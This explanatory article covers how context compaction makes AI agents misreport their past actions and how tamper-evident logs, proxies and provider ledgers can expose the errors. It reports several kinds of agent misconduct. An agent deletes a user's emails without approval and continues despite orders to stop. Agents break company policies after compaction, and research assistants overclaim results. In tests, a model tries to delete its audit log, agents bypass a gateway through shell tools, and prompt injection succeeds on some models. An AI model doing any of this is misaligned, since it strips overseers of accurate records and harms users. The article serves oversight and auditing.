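# Checking an AI agent's summary of its past actions against tamper-evident records

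## What compaction takes away from an agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can act, for example by running a command, querying a database, sending a message or paying out money. That software is called the harness, though some researchers call it a scaffold. The model itself only reads and writes text. To act, it writes a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. A request and its result make up one tool call. Anthropic describes this loop in Claude Code, its coding agent, where the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats until the task is complete.

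The model has no memory between steps other than this text. Anything it knows about its past actions must be in the context window, the limited amount of text it can read at one time. Developers measure that text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. Every tool call adds tokens, and the window fills. Anthropic offers windows of 1 million tokens on most of its current models, but many models have smaller windows. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts an average run on two long software and machine-learning benchmarks at several hundred thousand tokens. Even before the window is full, response quality degrades as a conversation grows, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* gives as a reason to keep the context small.

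The harness therefore compacts the context by replacing the older parts with something shorter, usually a summary written by a model. From then on, the agent works from the summary. If the summary is wrong about an action, the agent bases its next decision on the mistake. Catching the mistake requires a record of what happened and a way to show that nobody has altered the record since.

### A refund agent with eight tool calls

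In a hypothetical example, an agent handles refund requests for an online shop. Its only user message asks it to process the requests under the shop's refund policy, and the harness keeps that message in its own log. The agent then makes eight tool calls.

| Record | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | List refund requests | 14 open |
| R1 | Read the refund policy | Limit 200 dollars |
| R2 | Refund order 1041, 180 dollars | Success |
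| R3 | Refund order 1057, 90 dollars | Timeout |
| R4 | Look up the refund for order 1057 | 404, not found |
| R5 | Refund order 1057, 90 dollars | Success |
| R6 | Search mail for "chargeback" | 2 messages |
| R7 | Tell finance that 12 requests are pending | Sent |

Now the harness compacts the context, and the model writes a summary that contains six claims about the run.

| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
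| A | 14 requests were open. |
| B | The agent refunded 180 dollars on order 1041. |
| C | The refund for order 1057 timed out, and the agent must still issue it. |
| D | There were no chargeback emails. |
| E | The user approved refunds above 200 dollars. |
| F | Finance is content with the pace. |

Some of these claims are wrong. An agent that acted on C would pay a customer twice. The error isn't apparent from C's wording, because it is normal for a refund agent's notes to include a refund that timed out and is still owed.

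### Forms of compaction in use

Most harnesses have the working model summarise its own work so far. The harness adds a prompt asking for the summary, discards the old messages and starts a fresh context from the summary. Salle and colleagues name Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Cursor among the products that rely on some form of this.

What a summary keeps then depends largely on the prompt. The default one in Anthropic's client library, which Anthropic's *Context editing* prints in full, asks for a task overview, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and context to preserve, including any promises made to the user. Neither this prompt nor the shorter default for summaries on Anthropic's servers, given in Anthropic's *Compaction*, asks the model to name the tool call behind a statement. The prompt in OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), a now-archived recipe for customer-support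 agents, is stricter. It instructs the model to list tool calls with their outcomes in chronological order and to mark uncertain facts as unverified.

Prompts have limited control over how much survives compaction, at least in smaller models. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of 8 to 120 billion parameters. As the input grew from about 2,000 tokens to about 98,000, the average summary grew only from 981 tokens to 3,015, so its share of the input fell from 48% to 3%. Asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a "concise" one barely changed the length. Ten runs on identical input produced ten different summaries, and the differences tended to widen on longer inputs. The tests used question answering and long dialogues, not payments or file edits, and larger models may be more consistent. Still, an auditor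 should not expect to reproduce a summary by running the compaction again, so the harness has to store the one the agent actually used.

In long runs, the harness compacts more than once. With a threshold of 160,000 tokens, the GPT models tested by Salle and colleagues compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. If each new summary covers the whole context, it also covers the previous summary, so an old mistake can carry over with no tool result beside it to contradict it. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, instead detects an existing summary and summarises only what came after it, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*.

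The timing of compaction can also matter. According to Anthropic, if its client library starts a compaction while a tool call is waiting for its result, the library removes that call from the history before the model writes the summary, and Claude issues the call again later if it is still needed. Repeating a file read is harmless, but repeating a refund is harmless only if the harness had not yet run the first call. Anthropic lists tasks that need precise recall of early details, or exact state across many variables, as less suited to this kind of compaction, and issuing refunds is such a task.

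Another approach keeps the calls but clears their old results. Anthropic's version replaces each old result with a placeholder and keeps the three most recent pairs of call and result whole. Developers can also set it to clear the arguments of the old calls. Applied to the refund agent after R7, the default would leave R5, R6 and R7 intact and clear the results of R0 to R4. The agent would still see that R5 succeeded, so claim C would be hard to reach. It would no longer see the 200-dollar limit from R1, but it could read the policy again. Anthropic describes clearing as a method for old results that the agent can fetch again. The agent can safely repeat R1, but repeating R3 would send out money. Claude can also save notes to memory files before the results are cleared, but those notes are again the model's own account of what it did.

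Trimming is a cruder method in which the harness drops the oldest messages and keeps the rest word for word. OpenAI says it carries less risk of "summary drift", because no model rewrites anything, but that it loses early constraints and identifiers abruptly. OpenAI's sample code keeps the last few user turns, where a turn is a user message and everything after it until the next one. The refund run has only one user message, so this code would remove nothing from it, however many tool calls it held. Inspect's trimming instead keeps 80% of the conversation's messages by default, along with all system and input messages.

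A harness can also save the transcript, the full history of the run, to a file before it compacts, and tell the agent where the file is. Salle and colleagues tested giving agents both a summary and a saved transcript on PaperBench, in which agents reproduce published machine-learning research. The two models with 1-million-token context windows scored close to what they scored with a summary alone, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped from 0.38 to about 0.24. A saved transcript is necessary for checking a summary, but on this evidence, telling the agent where to find it does not improve the agent's work.

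Some model providers also offer compaction on their own servers. Anthropic's server can write a summary when the developer's code requests one (the option Anthropic recommends) or when the input reaches a set size. Either way, the developer can keep recent turns word for word. OpenAI also compacts on request or at a threshold, but it returns an encrypted item instead of a summary.

### Triggers, and what an outsider can read

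Harnesses that trigger compaction by the share of the context window in use usually compact late. Salle and colleagues put the common range at 90 to 95%, and Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* gives 90% as the default for Docker's agent. The model providers' own services mostly compact at a fixed number of tokens. In the table, an outsider is anyone other than the model's provider who has access to what the harness receives, such as the shop that runs the refund agent or an auditor the shop hires.

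| Software and method | Default trigger | What an outsider can read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API, summary at a threshold | 150,000 input tokens in the version of January 2026; developers can set 50,000 or more | The summary |
| Anthropic API, clearing of tool results | 100,000 input tokens | The full history, which the client keeps |
| Anthropic client library, summary | 100,000 tokens | The summary |
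| OpenAI API, server-side compaction | The developer's own threshold; 200,000 tokens in OpenAI's example | Any messages the server retains; the compacted item is unreadable |
| UK AISI's Inspect, several methods | 90% of the window | The full history, which Inspect keeps apart from the model's input |

OpenAI describes its compacted item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". An earlier version of its documentation, which a user quotes in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, says that user messages stay verbatim, while one encrypted item replaces the assistant's messages, the tool calls and their results. If the refund agent had run on such a service, the shop could have seen it refund order 1057 a second time without being able to tell whether the compacted item contained something like claim C or the model made a mistake afterwards. The shop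 could ask the model for a separate, readable summary, but the agent would still be working from the compacted item.

An auditor who can read an agent's summary may still be checking an incomplete text. In a 2026 proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects agents to code editors and other client programs, benbrandt notes that some agent software exposes a displayable summary, while other software exposes only signals at the start and finish of compaction, or an encrypted result. The proposal adds a standard field for the summary. This field holds only the displayable part, without hidden instructions, and the history that actually replaces the original in the model's context may contain more.

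### The summary, the transcript and the world

After compaction, there are three accounts of what happened in the refund run, and any two of them can disagree. The first is the summary, which the model reads. The second is the transcript, if the harness kept one. OpenAI tells developers they may drop the items before the latest compaction to keep requests small, and a harness that does this without saving a copy has no transcript left. The third is the state of the world, which for this agent means the payment provider's ledger, the shop's mailbox and what the finance team now believes.

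Claim C conflicts with the transcript, which contains R5. R3 shows that the transcript can be an incomplete record of what happened. The timeout means that the harness stopped waiting. The payment provider may never have received the request, may have refused it, or may have carried it out and answered too late. The "not found" in R4 is good evidence that no refund existed at that moment, and the agent acted on it, but only the provider's ledger can confirm whether the request went through.

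Looking up the information again does not fully replace the transcript either. If the shop changes its policy next week, the agent will find the new limit, not the one that applied at R1. This is less of a problem for coding agents. After a compaction, Claude Code rereads up to five recently modified files, although it restores only the path of a file longer than 5,000 tokens. Salle and colleagues argue that compaction does less harm on current benchmarks because the agent's progress stays on disk. A refund agent's progress consists of payments, which the shop can learn of only from the provider or its own records.

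### Hashes, signatures and authentication codes

A transcript is typically an ordinary file. Clawdbot's *Context Window & Compaction*, for instance, describes an agent that stores its session history, including summaries, as lines of structured text. Anyone with write permission can change "success" to "timeout" in such a file without leaving a trace, and in some set-ups the agent has that permission. Cryptography can make such changes detectable.

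A hash function H turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called the hash. The commonly used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, which programs usually print as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same data always produces the same hash, while changing even one character, such as 90 dollars to 80 in R5, produces an unrelated hash. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. The harness computes h = H(R5) when it writes the record and stores h somewhere safe. An auditor later computes the hash of the stored record and compares it with h. Because computing a hash requires no secret, someone who can change both the record and the stored hash can replace them with a matching pair. Hashing each record separately also doesn't reveal whether someone has deleted a record along with its hash, a gap that hash chains address.

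A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature s from a record m. Anyone with the public key can then check s against m, and the check succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly m. If the payment provider signed the result of R5, neither the model nor the harness could have made that result up. This guarantee depends on the private key staying secret. If the model can run commands on a machine where the key is in a readable file, it can use the key to sign any record.

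A message authentication code, or MAC, uses one secret key k for both writing and checking. The writer computes t = MAC(k, m) and stores t with the record, and the checker recomputes the code and compares. HMAC, the most familiar construction, builds the code from a hash function such as SHA-256 and takes far less computation than a typical signature. But anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one. A harness that keeps k away from the model can use MACs to detect changes the model has made to the records. MACs are much less useful to an outside auditor, because the organization being audited holds k and could have written both the record and the code just before the audit.

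Records protected this way are tamper-evident, which means that later alterations can be detected but not prevented. This doesn't guarantee that a record is accurate. If a faulty tool had returned "success" for R5 without paying anybody, the hash of R5 would still match and the harness's signature would still verify, because the record would be exactly as the harness wrote it. Similarly, R7 is evidence that the agent told finance that 12 requests were pending, but not that 12 was the right number. And if the harness had run a ninth tool call, such as a refund on another order, and never recorded it, all eight records would still pass every test.

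## How a summary misreports past actions

Claims A and B in the refund agent's summary match the records. The other four are wrong or unsupported, and the type of error affects what the agent does next.

### Types of error

The table places claims C to F by type and adds made-up examples for the types that this summary happens not to contain.

| Type of error | Example | What the agent may do next |
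|---|---|---|
| Omitted action | R5 is missing (claim C) | Refund order 1057 again |
| Failure reported as success | "Order 1057 refunded", written after the timeout in R3 | Close the request although the customer has no money |
| Success reported as failure | "The refund for order 1041 failed" | Refund order 1041 again |
| Changed count or identifier | No chargeback emails, although R6 found 2 (claim D) | Refund a customer who has already got the money back through a bank |
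| Plan reported as an action | "Emailed both customers", when the agent only meant to | Leave the customers uninformed |
| Invented call or message | The user approved refunds above 200 dollars (claim E) | Pay refunds that the policy forbids |
| Lost order or time | "Refunded order 1057; lookup found no refund" | Conclude that the refund failed and issue it again |
| Lost source | Finance is content with the pace (claim F) | Treat a guess as feedback from finance |

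Claim C shows how an omission can make a true statement false. The claim would have been correct right after R4, but the summary leaves out R5, so it presents finished work as pending.

A summary that changes the order of events can reverse their meaning. R4 found no refund and the refund call in R5 then succeeded, which suggests that the customer has the money. If the summary swapped the two calls, the provider would appear to have accepted the refund and then had no record of it. A summary can also mislead by omitting dates. A mailbox search on Monday is poor evidence of what the mailbox contains on Friday, but an agent reading an undated summary has no reason to search again.

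Claim E may come from the 200-dollar limit in R1, which a model condensing the run could have attributed to the user instead of the policy. An approval wrongly credited to the user is especially risky because the agent may treat it as permission. Claim F has less support, since R7 records a message to finance but no record contains a reply. If the model guessed, the summary now mixes its guess with things the agent observed.

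Omissions seem to be the most common type of error. They made up about 90% of the compaction failures found in tests of Slipstream, a 2026 system for validating compaction. Salle and colleagues traced 269 user instructions through real coding sessions and found that the summaries contradicted 3 of them and left out nearly 50. Neither result shows how often summaries invent tool calls or present plans as actions.

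### Why the agent cannot find the error in the summary

Suppose that, after the lookup in R4, the agent had instead moved on to the mail search, meaning to return to order 1057 later, and had never made the call in R5. A model summarising that run could also write claim C, and this time the claim would be correct. The agent reads the same words in both cases, so it can't tell from them which run it is in.

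Let h₁ be the original history, h₂ the altered one and s a summary that both can produce. A test that reads only s gives the same answer for h₁ and h₂, so it must be wrong about claim C in one of them. Adding randomness doesn't help, because a test that rejects C with probability p is right with probability p in h₁ and 1 − p in h₂, an average of one half. The same limit applies when someone asks the model whether it is sure, or gives the summary to a second model for review.

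Compaction shortens the text so much that many different histories must share a summary, because there are far more possible long histories than short summaries. Some of these histories will differ only in details that no claim mentions. The agent may also know from experience that summaries are usually right, or that items marked "still to do" are often out of date, and it can be more careful with those items. But it can only use this experience to judge how much to trust such claims in general, not to identify which claims in this summary are true.

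Sometimes a summary contradicts itself, so the agent can detect a mistake from the text alone. Suppose the refund agent's summary had also included a message telling finance that 12 requests were pending. With 14 requests open, one refunded and one still owed, 13 should be pending. The agent would know there was a mistake, but not whether it was in claim C or in the message to finance.

The agent can also look at the present state of the world. This works for claim C, because repeating the lookup from R4 should now show the refund. It works less well in other cases:

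- **Sent messages:** The agent can't open finance's inbox to see what it sent. A folder of sent mail would help, but that folder is itself a stored record.
- **Deleted things:** If an email is gone, the mailbox can look the same whether the agent deleted it, someone else did or it never arrived.
- **Actions without a trace:** Searches and reads usually change nothing, so no later inspection can show whether the agent ran R6.

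A model may notice that information is missing when someone asks for it. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, had Claude compress 2,000 facts about drug compounds into about 3,000 characters and then asked for 20 of them. It answered 8 correctly and said it did not have the information for the other 12. The exact share of correct answers deserves little weight, because 3,000 characters can hardly hold 40% of 2,000 such facts. But the model recognised the gaps only because someone asked for specific facts. An agent that has lost an instruction has no reason to ask about it, and nothing in claim C prompts a question about R5.

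### An instruction lost from an inbox task

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described how OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her own computer, deleted her emails. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her posts. Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction". The agent began deleting emails and continued despite her orders to stop, until she killed its processes.

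The explanation comes from Yue herself, as AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* notes. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she allowed for another cause, writing that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files but might have missed something. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that she had given her instruction only in the chat, whereas the contents of OpenClaw's memory file survive compaction.

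Afterwards, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without her approval. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question restated the instruction. A model that had lost the instruction could have answered the same way.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and a compaction prompt chosen to match the incident. The agent could list, read and delete emails. The user asked for suggestions and added "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. A scripted message such as "continue" then prompted the agent to go on but did not authorise any deletion.

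Before compaction, the agent deleted no emails in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 of them, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the instruction. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. When the scripted message repeated the instruction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions instead of 30. The lost instruction therefore accounts for much of the harm but not all, and rewritten tasks may explain some of the rest. The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five versions of the message, so they are not 100 fully independent trials.

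The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. In most of the other 75, the agent still deleted nothing, so good behaviour after compaction is not evidence that the summary is complete.

### How much summaries lose

Wang and colleagues also measured the loss on a larger scale. They wrote 15 constraints (instructions about how to carry out a task) and inserted them one at a time into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, usually in the first user message. Several models then summarised the conversations, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each constraint was still present. On average, the compaction methods kept 17% of the constraints. Two methods that didn't use a model to summarise kept practically none. One of them kept only the last five turns, and the other deleted less important words.

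On one set of agent conversations, the share of constraints kept in the summary reached about 90% when the input was only 10,000 tokens long. Most of the summarising models also kept a constraint more often when it came near the end, close to the request for a summary. Labelling a constraint as important helped somewhat, raising the share kept from 9% to 22% in one set-up with gpt-oss-120b.

Salle and colleagues report a much higher figure. They took 44 sessions containing at least one compaction from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions between users and agents. They used Claude Sonnet 5 to extract 269 constraints that were still in force and judge whether the next summary preserved them. By Claude's judgments, the summaries dropped 19% of the constraints. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the loss was 24.5%.

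Summaries dropped about 6% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but about 36% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and about 37% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model's summary keeps the information needed to continue the task, which doesn't include what the model must not do.

The figures of 17% and 81% can both be right because they describe different instructions in different conversations. More than a third of the SWE-chat constraints were feature requirements, while Wang and colleagues tested only constraints that leave the main goal unchanged. The closest match in SWE-chat is the process instructions and scope exclusions, and the summaries kept about 64% of those. Wang and colleagues also built each long chat by joining an average of 128 separate conversations, so an instruction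 from the first one could look irrelevant by the end. In SWE-chat, each user was working through a real session, and their instructions were usually connected to the surrounding work.

The choice of model also matters. Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller models, whereas the SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code. The one proprietary model they tested, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 6.7% and 98% of the constraints, depending on the setting. Joined conversations can't be the whole explanation, because no compaction method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that came from real GitHub issues and appeared in unbroken coding runs.

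These rates don't transfer directly to tool calls. If models tend to keep what they need to continue, a summary may be more likely to include a completed refund than an instruction to ask before refunding, but neither team measured this.

### Repeated compaction

Each time a harness compacts an agent's context, the summary can omit a rule. Salle and colleagues studied this with ProgramBench, in which an agent receives a program it can run but not read, along with its documentation, and must write new source code that behaves the same way. The first message sets three rules against cheating: the agent may not copy the original program, may not use the internet and must produce an original implementation. All the agents ran in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness whose summary prompt included an instruction to list constraints that should persist.

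On average, the first summary lacked 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth lacked 1.93 and the thirtieth lacked 2.65. Once a summary has lost a rule, nothing restores it. One author checked 110 of the judging model's verdicts by hand. Most of the disagreements were cases where the model had counted a missing rule as present, so the real losses may be slightly larger.

Part of the increase may come from the mix of models. At the lowest compaction threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about 5 times per run across the benchmarks and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times, so the later averages probably come mostly from models that lose more rules. On average, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the rules, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. GPT-5.3-Codex therefore kept 9% of the rules and Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83%, a wider gap than the one between 17% and 81%.

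Zahn and Chana found a similar pattern when they scattered 20 unusual project decisions, such as a retry limit of 7 instead of 3, through a simulated conversation of 88 turns. The model retained 91% of the decisions after one compaction, 62% after two and 46% after three, and it continued working without any sign that it had lost the others. The text also shrank with each round, from a ninth of its original length to about a thirty-first, so the test can't separate the effect of repetition from that of length. Zahn and Chana also use the result to argue for their own system, which stores facts outside the context.

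### Effects on the agent's work

Losing rules had little effect on benchmark scores. Salle and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on selected tasks from PaperBench, ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, the last of which has an agent further train a small language model. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about 1 million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, with a window of 400,000, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above. The PostTrainBench results were too variable to interpret, and Gemini rarely compacted.

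This is serious evidence against the expectation that compaction ruins long tasks. But the agents could reread only their progress from disk, not rules that existed only in the conversation, and a score based on tests passed may not fall when an agent breaks such a rule.

Salle and colleagues also compared five compaction methods at the lowest threshold:

- a plain summary by the working model
- a plain summary combined with clearing old tool results
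- a plain summary plus a full transcript saved to a file
- a summary written after removing the model's older reasoning
- a summary by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5

No method beat the plain summary. Removing the reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43, and so did using Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither change clearly affected Claude Opus 4.6, so developers can't assume a method tested on one model is safe for another.

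It is harder to establish whether agents break the rules their summaries have dropped. On ProgramBench, Salle and colleagues checked each rule after each compaction. Agents broke the rule in 23 of 3,940 cases where the summary had dropped it and in 3 of 1,040 where the summary had kept it. In SWE-chat, among constraints that came up again, agents violated 7 of 24 dropped ones and 26 of 137 preserved ones. The odds of a violation were about twice as high for dropped rules in both settings, but chance could explain either difference. In 10 of the 12 runs where Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it first did so before any compaction.

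A more controlled test in *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. Each scenario gives an agent a company policy, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later asks for something the policy forbids. Chen ran nine such tasks on seven models, with 1,323 episodes across all conditions. With the full policy in the context, no agent broke it. After one compaction, agents broke it in 30% of episodes, compared with 47% when they had never seen a policy. In a separate test of repeated compaction, the rate reached 78% after four rounds.

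Agents never broke the policy in the 90 episodes where it remained in the summary, but broke it in 38% of the 315 where it did not. These counts include episodes in which Chen had added text to push the policy out of the summary. A further test on one model, GLM-5.1, isolates the cause better. A summary without the policy led to violations in 60% of episodes, and putting the policy back into the same summary eliminated them. A long, uncompacted context also led to no violations, so length alone did not cause them.

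Chen used very short summaries and always followed them with a forbidden request, which makes violations more likely than in ordinary use. In SWE-chat, by comparison, half of the dropped constraints never came up again. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific policies but by only 6 for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing a secret key. The shop's 200-dollar limit is company-specific, and the refund agent learned it from a tool result. In a test on three models, compaction raised violations by 33 percentage points for policies that arrived in tool results, but did not raise them for policies in a system message, which the harness preserved.

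Wang and colleagues, like Chen, greatly reduced the problem by storing the constraints separately and adding them back after each compaction. Wang and colleagues retained more than 90% of the constraints when a small model collected them, and Chen's agents returned to zero violations in the main test. This is practical for rules because they are few and short, but adding back the full history of tool calls would undo the compaction.

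## Deciding who writes the records and what they contain

The shop therefore has to keep the history of tool calls in records outside the context. Those records can expose a mistake in the summary only if whoever made the mistake could not also change the records, so the shop has to decide who writes them before deciding what they contain.

### Who might falsify a record

In the mildest case, the model makes mistakes without meaning to deceive anyone, but its notes can be wrong in the same ways as its summaries. In *K-Dense BYOK*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source research assistant they built partly in response to this problem. In their earlier benchmark of nine frontier models, overclaiming was the most common failure, appearing in 31.4% of the assessments by AI judges.

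An agent with write access to its own log can change it. It might delete the log as clutter or edit a record to match its own account of what happened. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) presents a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy before they run. In one of four live tests, a model tried to delete the audit log, and the gateway denied the call.

Text from outside can steer the agent, which is called prompt injection. One of the two emails that R6 found might contain instructions to refund another order and to note that the user approved it. Kodathala ran eight attack scenarios on 15 models, five times each, and counted a model as refusing only if it never made the dangerous call. Among the 14 models that completed all eight scenarios, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%. A log is therefore unreliable if its accuracy depends on the model resisting such text.

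The operator, here the shop, controls the harness and may want to alter records during a dispute with a customer. An intruder on the agent's host can do anything the harness can, including signing with any key stored there.

### Where to make the record

The model's own notes are the easiest record to produce. The harness can also write a record, since it runs every call. A proxy, a program that calls pass through on their way to the tools, can keep its own log, as can the tool's server, which for refunds belongs to the payment provider. A separate machine can store copies of records made elsewhere and accept only additions. The table shows when each party could falsify a record in each place.

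| Who might falsify it | Model's notes | Harness | Proxy | Tool's server | Separate machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that errs | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Agent that can write to files | Yes | If it can reach the log | If it can reach the log | No | Not once a copy has arrived |
| Outside text that steers the agent | Yes | If the agent can reach the log | If the agent can reach the log | No | Not once a copy has arrived |
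| Operator | Yes | Yes | If the operator runs it | If the operator runs it | If the operator runs it |
| Intruder on the agent's host | Yes | Yes | If it runs on that host | No | Not once a copy has arrived |

K-Dense BYOK keeps two of these records. The agent writes a notebook of its hypotheses and decisions, and the application logs the agent's tool calls. The agent has no tool for writing to the log. However, the log is a text file in the project folder, and the agent runs commands under the user's account, so it could presumably change the log with a shell command. This is the condition in the table's harness column.

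aiAuthZ puts a proxy on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. By default, this gateway only allows or denies a call, and the agent's own software then carries it out. Its log would show that the gateway allowed R5, but not that the refund succeeded. Kodathala also offers a mode in which the gateway forwards the permitted call itself, which puts it in a position to see the result.

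The operator is the hardest party to guard against. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format for AI agents and recommends that a component independent of the agent write the records, because it has no incentive to omit or alter anything. That is reasonable when a gateway guards against the agent, but not when the shop under suspicion runs the gateway. Sharif's stronger recommendation is to keep two copies of the log and compare them every hour or every day. One copy is for everyday searches, and the other accepts only additions and is run by someone other than the agent's operator.

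No single source of records is enough. The harness can record every call it runs, but the agent may be able to tamper with those records. The payment provider's ledger is well out of the agent's reach but covers only payments. A sensible arrangement for the shop is to have the harness or a proxy record every call, send each record immediately to a machine run by an outside party, and check the stored records against the provider's ledger.

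### Actions that nobody recorded

A log is complete if it records every event it should cover. None of the protections described so far guarantees this, because an agent can act in a way that nobody logs. If the refund agent can run shell commands and knows the payment provider's access key, it can send the provider a refund request without using the refund tool.

Kodathala observed this kind of bypass in tests with two agent runtimes. When the runtimes' built-in shell, file and web tools stayed on alongside the gateway, the model used them to perform the sensitive action and never consulted the gateway. The gateway's log would have been free of errors but missing that action.

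Kodathala suggests three ways to close the gap. The weakest is a program that scans the agent's configuration and reports a failure if overlapping tools are still on. A stronger one is to set up the network so that traffic can leave only through the gateway. The strongest is to keep the access keys on the gateway, so that the agent refers to a key by name and the gateway inserts it only after allowing the call. In the refund example, a shell command could still contact the payment provider, but it couldn't issue a refund without the key. This works only if the agent can't reach another usable key, such as one an employee saved on the same computer.

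Recorders that watch from outside have blind spots of their own. Brueckner and colleagues list several in K-Dense BYOK:

- Jobs that run on rented cloud machines don't appear in the log.
- If a helper agent hands work to another helper, the main agent's log misses the second one.
- The log shows which files changed during a command, but not what the command did internally.
- A change that preserves a file's size and modification time goes unnoticed.

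Their recorder at least labels each link between a step and a file as observed, inferred from the timing of changes, or only declared by the model, and it never relabels a declared link as inferred or observed. An auditor can then give a declared link no more weight than a statement in the summary.

Logs can also be incomplete because nobody managed to save all of them. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Brian Kuan, whose logging package is the subject of Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, Hugging Face's write-up describes roughly 17,600 actions over five days, and investigators could retrieve only some of the logs.

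### Comparing with the provider's log

The shop can look for missing records by comparing its log with one that the agent and the harness don't control. For refunds, it would download the payment provider's ledger for the period of the run and match each entry to a record. The records contain two successful refunds, 180 dollars for order 1041 and 90 dollars for order 1057, and one refund that timed out. The ledger could then show any of the following:

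- Two refunds totalling 270 dollars. This matches the records and means that the call in R3 did not go through.
- Two refunds for order 1057 and one for order 1041, totalling 360 dollars. The provider carried out R3 after the harness had stopped waiting, and the customer has received 90 dollars too much.
- A refund for an order that appears in no record. Someone or something issued it by an unrecorded route.

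The last result points to the agent only if the agent has its own account with the provider, because an employee might have issued the refund from a shared account. Matching is easier if every request carries a unique reference that the provider copies into its ledger, since amounts and order numbers can repeat. The shop should extend the comparison a little beyond the end of the run, because a refund may appear late and the two clocks may differ.

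A mail server's log can serve the same purpose for R7. It can confirm that a message was sent to finance at a certain time and reveal messages that the harness never recorded. Most servers are less useful for checking reads. A mail server may not record a search like R6, and no outside party logs the deletion of a file on the agent's own disk. For those actions, the records are complete only if the agent has no route that bypasses recording.

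### The fields of a record

A record needs enough detail for someone who wasn't present to test a claim against it. The table gives the fields for R5, with made-up values, beside their nearest equivalents in Sharif's draft.

| Field | Record R5 | Sharif's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 5 | None; a random identifier and the identifier of the previous record |
| Time | 14:06:31 UTC | Required, with the offset from UTC |
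| Session | Refund run of 12 June | Required |
| Actor | Refund agent, with software and model versions | Agent and software version required; model optional |
| Tool | Refund tool | Name required; version and server optional |
| Arguments | Order 1057, 90 dollars | Hash only |
| Result | The provider's full reply, or its hash | Hash only |
| Status | Success | One of five values |
| Approval used | The user's message and the policy read in R1 | Optional reference to a policy or an earlier decision |

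The recorder, not the model, should assign each record's sequence number. If the numbers jump from 4 to 6, a record is missing. Someone could still delete record 5 and renumber the rest, so the records also need hash chaining. Sequence numbers are a better guide to order than timestamps, because clocks drift and an operator can reset them. Sharif's format treats a timestamp earlier than the one before it as a failed check, so a routine clock correction in the middle of a run could make an honest log look altered.

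The actor field matters most when several agents or people can use the same tool. It should include the model version, because the shop may later want to know whether an update changed the agent's behaviour. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) also recommends logging the versions of prompts, tool definitions and safety policies.

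An auditor also needs the exact arguments. With only a hash of R5's arguments, the auditor can confirm a guess by hashing "order 1057, 90 dollars" in the right format and comparing the results, but can't find out which orders the agent refunded. Similarly, a hash of R6's result won't show that the search found two emails. Sharif bans raw inputs and outputs from the log and tells developers who need them to keep them in a separate system, so checking a summary would depend on that system. As a compromise, Kuan's package stores a hash beside a redacted summary, but its redaction relies on patterns for common kinds of secrets and personal data and can miss unusual ones. K-Dense BYOK keeps the arguments but shortens any longer than 4 kilobytes, so a long message could lose the part that an auditor needs.

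The status is the recorder's interpretation, so the record should also include the original result. In R4, the provider returned "404, not found". A recorder might mark this as a failure because 404 is an error code, or as a success because the lookup worked and found no refund. An auditor who saw only "failure" might conclude that the agent never learned whether a refund existed.

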